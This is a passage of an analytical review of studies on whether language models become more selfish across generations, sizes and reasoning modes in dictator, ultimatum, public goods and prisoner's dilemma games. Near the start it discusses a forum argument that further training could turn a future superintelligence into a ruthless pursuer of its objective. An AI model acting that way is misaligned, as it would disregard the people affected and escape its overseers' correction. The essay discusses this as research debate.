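The remaining step, that reproduced behaviour is not a value, depends on what "reproduced" means. If it means "learned from people", the step rules out too much. Models also learned what honesty and patience are from human text, and few people would conclude from this that a model's honesty is worthless or unreal. Li and Shirado compare a model's training with how children absorb cooperative norms in infancy, and we don't usually say that a generous adult has no values because her parents taught her to share.

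In the comments on the alignment forum post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), its author illustrates this dependence with a thought experiment. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had gone on to lie, the author argues, then a model trained on a written promise to be honest would learn to lie. Even deliberate training in honesty relies on how people in the training text used the word and what they did next. So anyone who disqualifies fairness because it came from human text has to disqualify honesty as well.

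The step is more plausible if "reproduced" has a narrower meaning, such as a response that appears only with the familiar wording of a familiar game. We expect behavior that reflects a value to persist when the story changes and to depend on what helps the other person. A model that gives away half its tokens whether each is worth one point or three to the recipient is following a formula. But then the argument's defenders must show that the earlier models' fairness was shallow in this way, and the fact that the models learned it from text doesn't show that.

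The forum author's own view, which matches neither argument, is that the niceness of today's models comes from pretraining on human text, and that enough further training toward an objective would dilute it until the model pursued that objective ruthlessly. The model would then lose its good behaviour because it had stopped imitating humans. But this prediction concerns systems that keep learning for long periods without human input, and the author describes such a superintelligence as systematically different from today's language models. The prediction therefore doesn't cover how much the next language model will give in a dictator game.

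### Gifts and rejected offers

A model that stops rejecting low offers and a model that stops giving as a dictator both move toward homo economicus, but the first change helps the other player and the second hurts them. Rejecting an offer of $1 out of $10 destroys all $10, of which $9 would have gone to the proposer. When a dictator gives away $3 of $10, the money moves to the other player and the total stays the same.

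When a model accepts a $1 offer that it would previously have rejected, the other player gets $9 instead of nothing. A responder who cared about both players equally and wanted the largest total payoff would accept every positive offer. A fall in rejections may mean that a model is less averse to unequal payoffs or less inclined to retaliate, but it is poor evidence that the model cares less about the other player's welfare.

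Rejecting low offers can still be justified. Li and Shirado treat costly punishment as a way to uphold cooperative norms, since one person pays for it and others benefit from better-behaved partners. If responders are known to refuse low offers, even selfish proposers offer more. This works less well in a single game between strangers, where the responder won't meet the proposer again and can only hope that the lesson reaches someone else. Fewer rejections are a loss only if upholding the norm, or giving the proposer what he deserves, is worth the money destroyed.

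Shrinking gifts fit the loss-of-values argument better, because keeping more benefits only the dictator. But keeping everything isn't obviously wrong, since the recipient may be no poorer than the dictator and a gift doesn't increase the total. The argument is stronger in games that multiply what a player passes on. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, withholding one point leaves a player 0.6 points better off and the other three a total of 1.2 points worse off.

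A model that copies people would tend to give money away as a dictator and reject low offers in the ultimatum game, since people do both. A model that gives generously and accepts any offer looks more like an assistant trained to be agreeable than like a typical human or homo economicus.

### Post-training as the source of the disposition

On a third account, the developer's post-training determines how selfish or generous a model is. Greater capability doesn't itself make a model more selfish or more generous, but it makes the model better at acting on the disposition it has. If one company's models became more selfish, the cause would be how that company trains them.

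Affonso is the main defender of this view. He attributes skill in competitive games to the mathematical and logical text that all developers use in pretraining, and differences in cooperation to post-training, where developers' methods differ. His main evidence is that cooperation fell across generations of one developer's models and rose across another's. He acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. But he also suggests that capability itself may increase cooperation within a generation, because larger models have more room to represent the cooperative norms in their training text.

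The mechanism is plausible. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer or other principal can use fine-tuning to give a model a chosen attitude to risk. Fairness may be just as adjustable, but that wouldn't show that post-training explains the differences between existing models.

Shapira and colleagues give a standard formula for the result of one common kind of post-training, in which the model earns rewards for good answers but pays a penalty for straying from its pretrained behaviour:

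π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*) / λ)

Here π₀(*x*) is the probability that the pretrained model gives answer *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward for that answer, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a pretrained model in the dictator game splits the money equally 40% of the time and keeps everything 60% of the time. Let λ be 0.5. If training gives a reward of 1 for the equal split and 0 for keeping everything, the weight on the equal split grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model ends up splitting equally 83% of the time. If training rewards keeping everything instead, the model ends up splitting equally 8% of the time. The two models started with the same knowledge and skill at arithmetic. Training could shift play in this way without rewarding the dictator game directly if, for example, a general reward for considerate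 answers carried over to the game.

The formula also shows how much this account depends on imitation. An answer that the pretrained model never gives still has a probability of zero after post-training, whatever its reward, so this kind of post-training only reweights what the model learned from human text. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, another forum post, describes a similar idea called persona theory, on which post-training selects one character from the many a model has learned. The post's author thinks the theory is incomplete for both present and future models.

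Researchers who attribute the drift to post-training disagree about whether it makes models more like people. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback partly explains why advanced models' preferences look more human. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models away from what people do and toward what people approve of. For example, the average human dictator gives well under half, but raters might prefer a model that gives half. People also retaliate, which raters may not approve of. Training for approval could therefore produce a model that gives generously as dictator and accepts almost any offer in the ultimatum game.

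Post-training and capability may also be hard to separate in practice. If every developer makes models more capable by rewarding correct answers, and that training favours textbook play, all their models will drift the same way. Li and Shirado suggest an explanation of this type, in which human feedback teaches models to give, while reasoning techniques bring a zero-sum outlook inherited from research on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is loose, because a reward for solving an equation involves no opponent, and a model doesn't acquire a technique's history by using it. But the explanation could still hold without that link if rewards for correct answers favour textbook play for some other reason.

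How long a trained disposition would last is also disputed. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the author argues that character training works only while the model stays close to its pretraining, so it should become less reliable as other training changes the model further. One commenter disagrees and thinks it more likely than not that early character training, maintained by further training and prompting, would leave us with "nice AIs".

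### What each account predicts

Standard dictator games can't show whether a model is losing its values or imitating people less, because its gifts would shrink either way. Varying the price of giving helps, because a model that gives out of copied habit may not respond to the price.

Affonso uses the known last round of a repeated game to distinguish models that treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself from models that cooperate only while the partner can still retaliate. A model might also cooperate in the last round because it failed to think ahead, so the test works best on models that have shown elsewhere that they can think ahead.

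When the model advises a player, it has no payoff of its own, so its advice reflects only how much weight it puts on that player's interests and on the other player's.

| Test | Loss of values | Loss of imitation | Post-training sets the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving | Gifts shrink as models become more capable, whoever the developer is | Older models give familiar shares, such as half, whatever the price of giving; capable models keep most or all of the money | Gifts differ by developer and can rise or fall between generations |
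| Altered payoffs | Older and newer models both respond, but newer ones put less weight on the other player's payoff | Older models repeat the familiar choice even when it no longer pays; capable models switch | Capable models from all developers respond, but differ in the weight they put on the other player's payoff |
| Known last round | Cooperation in the last round falls as capability rises | Older models cooperate about as often as people do; capable models defect | Equally capable models differ by developer, and some cooperate to the end |
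| Advising rather than playing | Capable models' advice shows less concern for the other player | Advice follows the question: the equilibrium for someone who asks for the solution, an equal split for someone who asks what is fair | Advice reflects what the developer rewarded and may differ from the model's own play |
| Conduct outside games | Models that play more selfishly also show less concern for others elsewhere | No connection with play in the games | A connection only where the same training shaped both |

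## Changes across model generations and sizes

Comparisons across model generations usually start from the generous chat models of 2023 and 2024. According to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), the earliest experiments of this kind had several GPT models play the dictator game. Affonso summarizes later work as showing that models cooperated more and offered more than a player maximizing only its own payoff would. Bini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed human-like traits in games.

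Not every early model was generous, though. GPT-3.5 weighted the other player's payment about as heavily as its own when Chen and colleagues tested it, but it gave only 15% as a dictator in an experiment by Polachek and colleagues, whose instructions encouraged low gifts. In the same experiment, GPT-4 gave 49% and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 8%. Of the ten models tested there, four were consistently more generous than the human comparison group, two were consistently less generous, and four varied with the stake. So whether later models look greedier depends partly on which early model and prompt we compare them with.

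Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm found more uniform generosity when they gave the dictator game to ten popular models from the United States, China and Russia. The models gave 41 to 68% more than people do, according to the news site Rambler. People give 28 to 30% of the money on average, so the models gave roughly 40 to 50%. When the rules also let the dictator take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people, and took less when they did. GPT-4-mini (presumably GPT-4o Mini) and Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama came closest to people.

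The researchers also read the models' explanations and found that larger gifts went with words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", and smaller ones with talk of rationality or maximising one's own payoff. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, gives an explanation similar to the imitation account. He says the training text contains many kinds of human decisions and arguments, and a model can reproduce any of them. The word counts fit that explanation but don't favour it over the others, since a model that gave half for any reason would probably mention fairness.

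### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso compared model generations directly by testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the three in this report as well as auctions, bargaining games and coordination games. Each of the 51,906 trials was one complete game, usually of ten rounds. He gave the models no standing instructions about who they were or what to aim for, and set the temperature to 1.0.

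His main measure is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative option, averaged over ten games. The table groups the rates by product line because a developer's Mini or Flash model is smaller and cheaper than its full-sized model of the same generation.

| Developer and line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
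| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full-sized | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

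Affonso's headline comparison for OpenAI is between GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated in 50.3% of rounds, and GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated in 1.5%. This mixes two product lines, since Nano models are smaller than Mini models, but cooperation still fell by 44 percentage points within the Mini line. Affonso overstates the practical effect when he writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. GPT-5 Mini defected in about 94% of rounds and GPT-4o Mini in about 50%, so defection less than doubled.

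OpenAI's full-sized models show no such collapse. GPT-5.3 cooperated far less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the difference. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 (45 to 62%) and GPT-5.4 (40 to 57%) overlap widely, so cooperation did not clearly change between those two models.

Google's models show the opposite trend, at least in the Flash line. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro as a sign that the rise extends beyond Flash models, but he doesn't discuss the drop of about 20 points in the next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which weakens the case for a steady rise. Anthropic's models show hardly any generational change, since all six belong to versions 4.5 and 4.6 and the larger ones all cooperated about 70% of the time.

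The results for size are more consistent than those for generation. Within the GPT-4.1 family, cooperation rose from 15.1% in Nano to 38.5% in Mini and 53.7% in the full model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Haiku. The exception is Gemini 3, whose Flash and Pro models cooperated at almost the same rate. If larger models are more capable, this pattern is the opposite of a general shift toward homo economicus as capability increases.

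The cooperative models did not seem worse at strategy either. Affonso compared how much models differed on each skill using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, meaning how many steps ahead a model reasons about other players. For cooperation, it is about 0.5 when calculated from his published rates. This describes the spread better than his "48-fold" gap between the most and least cooperative models, because GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate is so close to zero that raising it by one percentage point would cut the ratio to below 30.

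### How far the comparison holds

The cooperation rate includes the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go, and neither going nor staying at home is plainly the cooperative choice. It also includes four prisoner's dilemmas. In the harshest, a lone defector earns 7 points and the other player nothing, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Two players who took turns defecting would therefore earn more together (7 points per round) than two who always cooperated (6 points).

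The three public goods games are more of a worry. As Affonso describes them, the game multiplies four players' total contributions by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 and shares the result equally. Taken literally, this shrinks the pool. Ten tokens contributed at a multiplier of 0.8 become eight, so even a player who cared about everyone equally would contribute nothing. Affonso probably means the standard game, in which each player receives 0.8 tokens for every token in the pool. But if the prompts used the literal wording, low contributions in these games are not evidence of selfishness.

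Neither problem explains why OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions, because they all played the same ten games. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because Affonso ran two different experiments. Sixteen models, mostly small, played against one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials planned per combination. The nine frontier models (the developers' larger and more advanced ones) played only against fixed strategies, once per combination.

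A fixed strategy is a simple program such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. There were thirteen such programs for the prisoner's dilemma and three for most other games. If each frontier model played against thirteen of them in each of the four prisoner's dilemmas and three in each of the other six games, 52 of its 70 cooperation trials were prisoner's dilemmas. The actual totals, between 56 and 90, roughly match this estimate. The small models also played one another in all ten games, so prisoner's dilemmas should make up less of their average.

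Opponents also account for part of the apparent effect of size, because most models cooperate much more after the other player has cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that it could respond to, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did so in only 50%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% of the time after defection. If those two rates held, giving Haiku the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus would raise its overall cooperation by about 13 points, or 40% of the gap between them. By the same calculation, opponents' moves account for more than half of the gap between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1. These estimates are probably too high, since programs like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player who cooperates, and some of the cooperation Opus received was therefore a response to its own.

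OpenAI's fall in cooperation remains after this check. The Mini and Nano models were all in the larger experiment. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so no mix of opponents would bring its cooperation rate near 50%. Google's Flash models were also all in that experiment, so their rise doesn't depend on comparing the two designs either.

The cause of these changes is unclear. Affonso doesn't report how much reasoning he allowed the GPT-5 models, so the fall may partly reflect longer reasoning before each move. He also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality in the prompt, but never did so at scale. All the rates therefore come from one neutral style of prompt. They might differ under other prompts, since changing a prompt's content altered behaviour in about half of the comparisons in Bin Tareaf's experiments.

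Affonso argues that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The table he cites gives only averages and ranges for each developer, but his published rates allow a rough check. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, while separating the nine frontier models from the other sixteen accounts for about 36%. Those two groups also differ in opponents and mix of games, so I would not attribute the 36% to size alone. Still, the case for the developer as the dominant influence is weaker than Affonso suggests, and cooperation rates among OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

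### Gifts and offers

A cooperation rate is weak evidence of how a model divides money. Affonso's 38 games included the ultimatum and dictator games, but he reports far less about them. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money, around or slightly above the human average. OpenAI's newest models offered less, though he doesn't say how much. He also doesn't report how much any model gave in the dictator game.

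Affonso does compare cooperation with bargaining, using the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of 100 tokens at the same time and get nothing if the claims total more than 100. He states that a model that cooperates 70% of the time doesn't demand less in bargaining, because demands in matches between models ranged from 32 to 51% whatever the cooperation rate. But the only models that cooperated about 70% of the time were Anthropic's frontier models, and those never played against other models. His other figures suggest that they may demand less, since he puts Anthropic's demands at 32 to 41% and describes OpenAI's newest models as demanding more.

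In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, the average dictator gift rose from 8 to 24% of the stake between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average ultimatum offer rose from 2 to 38%. From OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, the gift fell. Both changes in giving are in the same direction as Affonso's results for the same developers' small models, which makes it harder to dismiss either as an accident of one prompt. But OpenAI's ultimatum offers rose over the same generations, which does not match Affonso's results. GPT-5.1's gift of 31% was also still slightly above the human average, while GPT-5 Nano's cooperation was close to zero.

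In *How does AI distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied only the ultimatum game. They varied the stake and told the model whether it faced a human or an AI. Some models came close to the homo economicus benchmark, and others resembled people. Some choices, which they call "altruistic", gave the responder more than half the pie. Proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human.

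In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated that experiment with five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro). The stakes ran from $10 to $10,000, and the scenarios covered every pairing of human and AI players. Across 6,832 proposals, each chatbot's average offer was between 30% and 47%. Gu did not find the extreme behaviour that Araujo and Uhlig had seen, either near the benchmark or above an equal split.

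At face value, this is a move toward human behaviour and away from homo economicus, but the comparison can't quite support the change over time claimed in Gu's title. Gu describes the earlier models as "research-grade", whereas a consumer chatbot comes with its company's own instructions and settings, which could move offers toward the middle without any change in the underlying model. Even a selfish proposer should offer 40% when low offers are likely to be rejected. Gu's result shows that these products no longer make offers that people would find strange, but it doesn't show whether the offers reflect concern for the responder.

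### Preferences and beliefs about risk

If models were becoming more like homo economicus in general, the change should also appear outside sharing games. In a study begun in 2023, Bini and colleagues tested for this in the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. In each family, they compared an older model with a newer one, and a large version of the newer model with a small one. Their questions came mostly from classic psychology experiments in which most people give an answer that economists consider irrational.

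In the first of two example questions, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you have just received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip that could cost you $1,000. Most people now take the coin flip. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cared only about the final amount would make the same choice both times.

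Newer and larger models made more of the typical human mistakes on questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. But newer and larger models did better on questions about beliefs, which test whether a model judges probabilities correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

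With so few questions, a difference of one or two answers means little, but two longer tasks gave similar results. In the first, models forecast the next numbers in a series. Small models, like people, predicted that each movement would last longer than it did, while large models came close to the true pattern. In the second, models were given a stock's price chart and chose how much to invest. Striking features of the chart influenced large models more than small ones, which made the large models more human-like on this task.

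Bini and colleagues suggest that large models are better at judging probabilities because more training data and computing power help them pick up statistical regularities. They also found that telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational on questions about both probabilities and preferences, so even the human-like preferences were not fixed.

These results suggest that consistency and prediction, two of the three properties of homo economicus, need not improve together. They don't measure the third, selfishness, because none of the preference questions asked the model to share anything. Skill with probabilities also doesn't guarantee good predictions about people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered every belief question correctly, yet it offered 2% of the pie in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues. Their instructions, however, may have led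 it to expect a responder who would accept a low offer.

### The newest models

The most recent results come from Saxena and colleagues, who tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models played seven roles in five games: the dictator game, both sides of the ultimatum and trust games, a public goods game, and a risk game in which the player opens boxes and loses everything if one holds a bomb.

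The researchers compared models with people using a test from the 2024 study by Mei and colleagues. They draw one answer from the model and one from a person, and the model wins if more people chose its answer than chose the person's. Suppose that half of all dictators give half the money, 30% give nothing and 20% all give the same other amount. A model that always gives half wins whenever the person drawn gave a different amount, which is 50% of the time. A randomly chosen person compared with another under the same rule wins only 31% of the time.

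By this measure, the newest models still play much like people. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average win rates about 27 percentage points higher than a player choosing at random, and Gemini 4 Argon's was about 23 points higher. Some language models scored higher than people do against each other. If these models had moved to the own-payoff benchmark in every role, they would probably have done much worse, since few people offer the smallest possible amount in the ultimatum game.

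However, the scores are averages over all seven roles and don't show how much any model gave. More than a third of human dictators keep everything, so a model could have become stingier in that role and lost little or nothing on this test, because keeping everything is a common human choice. All eight models were also trained after Mei and colleagues published their data, so they may have seen the human results.

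Saxena and colleagues also measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the human distribution, as a percentage of the range of possible answers. Model size had no consistent effect on this distance. GPT-6 Sol was about 7 percentage points further from people than the cheaper Luna, while Gemini 4 Argon was slightly closer than the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. A greater distance can mean more generosity, less generosity or less variety, so Sol's result does not show that it was less generous than people.

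Saxena and colleagues remark that frontier models often become "hyper-rational" on economic benchmarks, citing their own earlier study in which models traded in simulated asset markets. Pricing an asset correctly takes skill at prediction but doesn't involve deciding whether to share, so that study doesn't establish a general drift toward self-interest in the ultimatum, dictator and trust games.

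## Reasoning before choosing

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning more easily than the effect of a new model generation, because they can have the same model either answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o, then compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same developers.

### GPT-4o with and without written steps

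In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a public goods game as one of four players, who each had 100 points. Each player could put all 100 points into a common pool or keep them all. The game then doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each contribution of 100 points gave all four players 50 points. Contributing therefore left a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did.

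When GPT-4o answered immediately, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write out a set number of reasoning steps first, and prompted it again whenever it wrote too many or too few. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%. Adding more steps lowered it only slightly further, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials.

The researchers also tried reflection, in which they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect on that answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, to about 41%, because two rates out of 100 trials can only differ by whole percentage points.

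A model that contributes 96% of the time has little room to contribute more, so anything that makes its answers less predictable pulls the rate down toward 50%. Random switching could almost explain the 41% rate after reflection, but the 33% rate after 15 steps is too low for that. A request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong. Testing this would have required a condition in which GPT-4o first kept its points and then reflected.

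### Five models with and without reasoning

In the second experiment, each model played each of six games 100 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B can run with or without extended thinking, so Li and Shirado compared the two modes of each model. The other three pairs are separately released models, which the researchers assume have similar underlying training because they came out within months of each other.

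The dictator had 100 points and the recipient none. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players had 100 points and could give them all to the other player, who received double. The other three games measured costly punishment:

- **Ultimatum game:** the model played the responder and named its minimum acceptable offer out of 100.
- **Second-party punishment:** the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. It could pay 6 points to take 30 away from the partner.
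- **Third-party punishment:** one player had taken 30 points from another, who lost 50. The model, as an onlooker, could pay 6 points to take 30 away from the taker.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second for the reasoning model.

| Models compared | Dictator gift (% of points) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation (%) | Public goods: cooperation (%) | Minimum acceptable offer (% of points) | Second-party punishment (%) | Third-party punishment (%) |
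|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

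The reasoning model cooperated less or gave less in all 15 comparisons in the first three games, and 14 of the differences were significant at the 5% level. The exception was DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 already defected in 97 of 100 trials without a reasoning chain. So a model without a reasoning chain can also play like homo economicus, at least in one game.

The size of reasoning's effect on cooperation varies enormously. With thinking on, Claude still cooperated in more than 90% of trials, while Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating. These are the two cases in which researchers compared the same model with and without reasoning, so the difference between them is good evidence that the effect is not fixed. It presumably depends on how the developer trained the model to use its reasoning.

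Dictator gifts stayed above the homo economicus benchmark of zero. In four pairs they fell from 41–50% to 28–42%, closer to the human average of 28%. Only Qwen ended up well below that average.

The averages don't show how differently the models behaved from trial to trial, though. o1 gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials. If it split the points equally in the other 84, its average gift would be 42% with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, exactly as Li and Shirado report. So o1 almost certainly split the points equally most of the time and occasionally kept everything. DeepSeek-R1 gave close to 28% nearly every time, which matches the average human gift, but people's gifts vary more.

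R1's gift also depends heavily on the prompt. R1 gave nothing when Polachek and colleagues used instructions that encouraged low gifts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that thinking models gave more as dictators when researchers induced sadness in them.

### Why a fair player might defect

o1 shared equally in most dictator games but cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas, even though a gift in the prisoner's dilemma doubles in value. A purely selfish player wouldn't have shared in the dictator game. A fair-minded player who distrusts the partner could do both.

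In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players end with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player whose dislike of being behind (α) and dislike of being ahead (β) are both 0.6 would split equally as a dictator.

If her partner gives, giving is worth 200 to her, and keeping is worth 300 − 0.6 × 300 = 120. If her partner keeps, giving is worth 0 − 0.6 × 300 = −180, and keeping is worth 100. So she should give only if she thinks her partner is at least 78% likely to give. A reasoning chain that lowers her estimate below 78% would make her keep instead of give, without changing her preferences.

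This explanation works for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but it can't account for the smaller gifts in the dictator game, because the dictator doesn't have to predict a partner's choice. Reasoning reduced how much Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen gave away when nothing depended on trust.

The results are harder to interpret because Option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice in the games with two options. A model that tended to pick the first option would appear to favour both cooperation and punishment, and if reasoning weakened that tendency, both would fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of 400 such trials, and Qwen without thinking did so in 360. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future studies should randomise the order. The order can't be the whole explanation, though, because giving also fell in the dictator game, which has no such options.

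The models also didn't know that they would play only once. Every prompt described future interaction, trust and the preferable strategy as uncertain. Some of the ordinary models' cooperation might therefore have been strategic, and the benchmark of maximizing one's own payoff in a one-shot game doesn't strictly apply.

### Punishment

In the ultimatum game, a lower minimum acceptable offer is closer to what homo economicus would accept. The minimum fell for OpenAI, Google and Qwen, but only Qwen's fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. The minimum rose significantly for DeepSeek and Claude.

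DeepSeek's average threshold more than doubled, from 10% for V3 to 22% for R1. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that corresponds to a rise in α from about 0.13 to about 0.39. With reasoning, DeepSeek's model gave less as a dictator but demanded more as a responder. If reasoning had made it maximize only its own payoff, its threshold should have dropped.

In all five pairs, the reasoning model punished less when it was the injured party. When the models were onlookers, punishment fell with reasoning for OpenAI, Google and Qwen but rose from 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and from 97 to 100% for Claude. Homo economicus would never pay to punish in a game played once, yet even the least punitive reasoning models did so in 59% of the trials where they were onlookers.

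GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials on behalf of a stranger but in only 13% on its own behalf, although the cost and the penalty were the same. The offences differed, since the taker had actively harmed the stranger while GPT-4o's partner had only failed to return a gift, but Gemini 2.0 Flash punished both every time. So neither ordinary nor reasoning models have a single level of willingness to punish.

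### Ten rounds with the same group

In the third experiment, four players repeated the public goods game for ten rounds, and each player received 100 new points per round. Li and Shirado tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1, from all GPT-4o to all o1, and ran each mix 100 times. After each round, the models received a record of everyone's choices and earnings.

The researchers report that all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points in total on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures must exclude the 4,000 points each group was given, because a group that never contributed would still have those points at the end. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so the GPT-4o groups made about 39 of 40 possible contributions and the o1 groups about 7. Including the initial points, the average GPT-4o player ended with 1,983 points and the average o1 player with 1,185.

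In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, because it received a share of what GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed a little more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. The o1 players still earned less than they would have in a group where everyone contributed.

A player who cares only about her own payoff need not play as o1 did. Suppose the other three players contribute every round until someone keeps their points, and never contribute again after that. If she contributes, she gets 200 points per round. If she keeps her points once, she gets 250 in that round but only 100 in each later one, so she gains 50 points once and then loses 100 every round.

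If δ is the chance that another round follows, contributing is at least as good for her when:

200 / (1 − δ) ≥ 250 + 100δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3

A selfish player should therefore contribute if the chance of another round is always at least one in three and she expects the others to play this way. This is a case of the folk theorem, under which self-interest can sustain cooperation when players are likely enough to meet again. Never contributing is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to keep their points does best by keeping hers. The backward induction that rules out cooperation requires a known last round, which these models didn't have.

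The low earnings of the o1 groups don't show that o1 is a better homo economicus than GPT-4o, because four selfish players who looked further ahead and trusted one another to do the same could have earned far more. Li and Shirado also note that o1 doesn't defect mechanically, since it responded to what others did and cooperated somewhat more when its starting endowment was larger. A player interested only in points would have no reason to respond to the endowment, because a player loses the same share of each contribution at any level of wealth.

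### Groups that can reward and punish

Experiments with people often let players penalise those who don't contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same option. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.

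Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens. They could spend one token to give someone else one, or spend one to take three away. If everyone in that group contributed everything and nobody used a sanction, each player earned 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributed, each earned 40. The researchers based their design on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which is also the source of the human figures.

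| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
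| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

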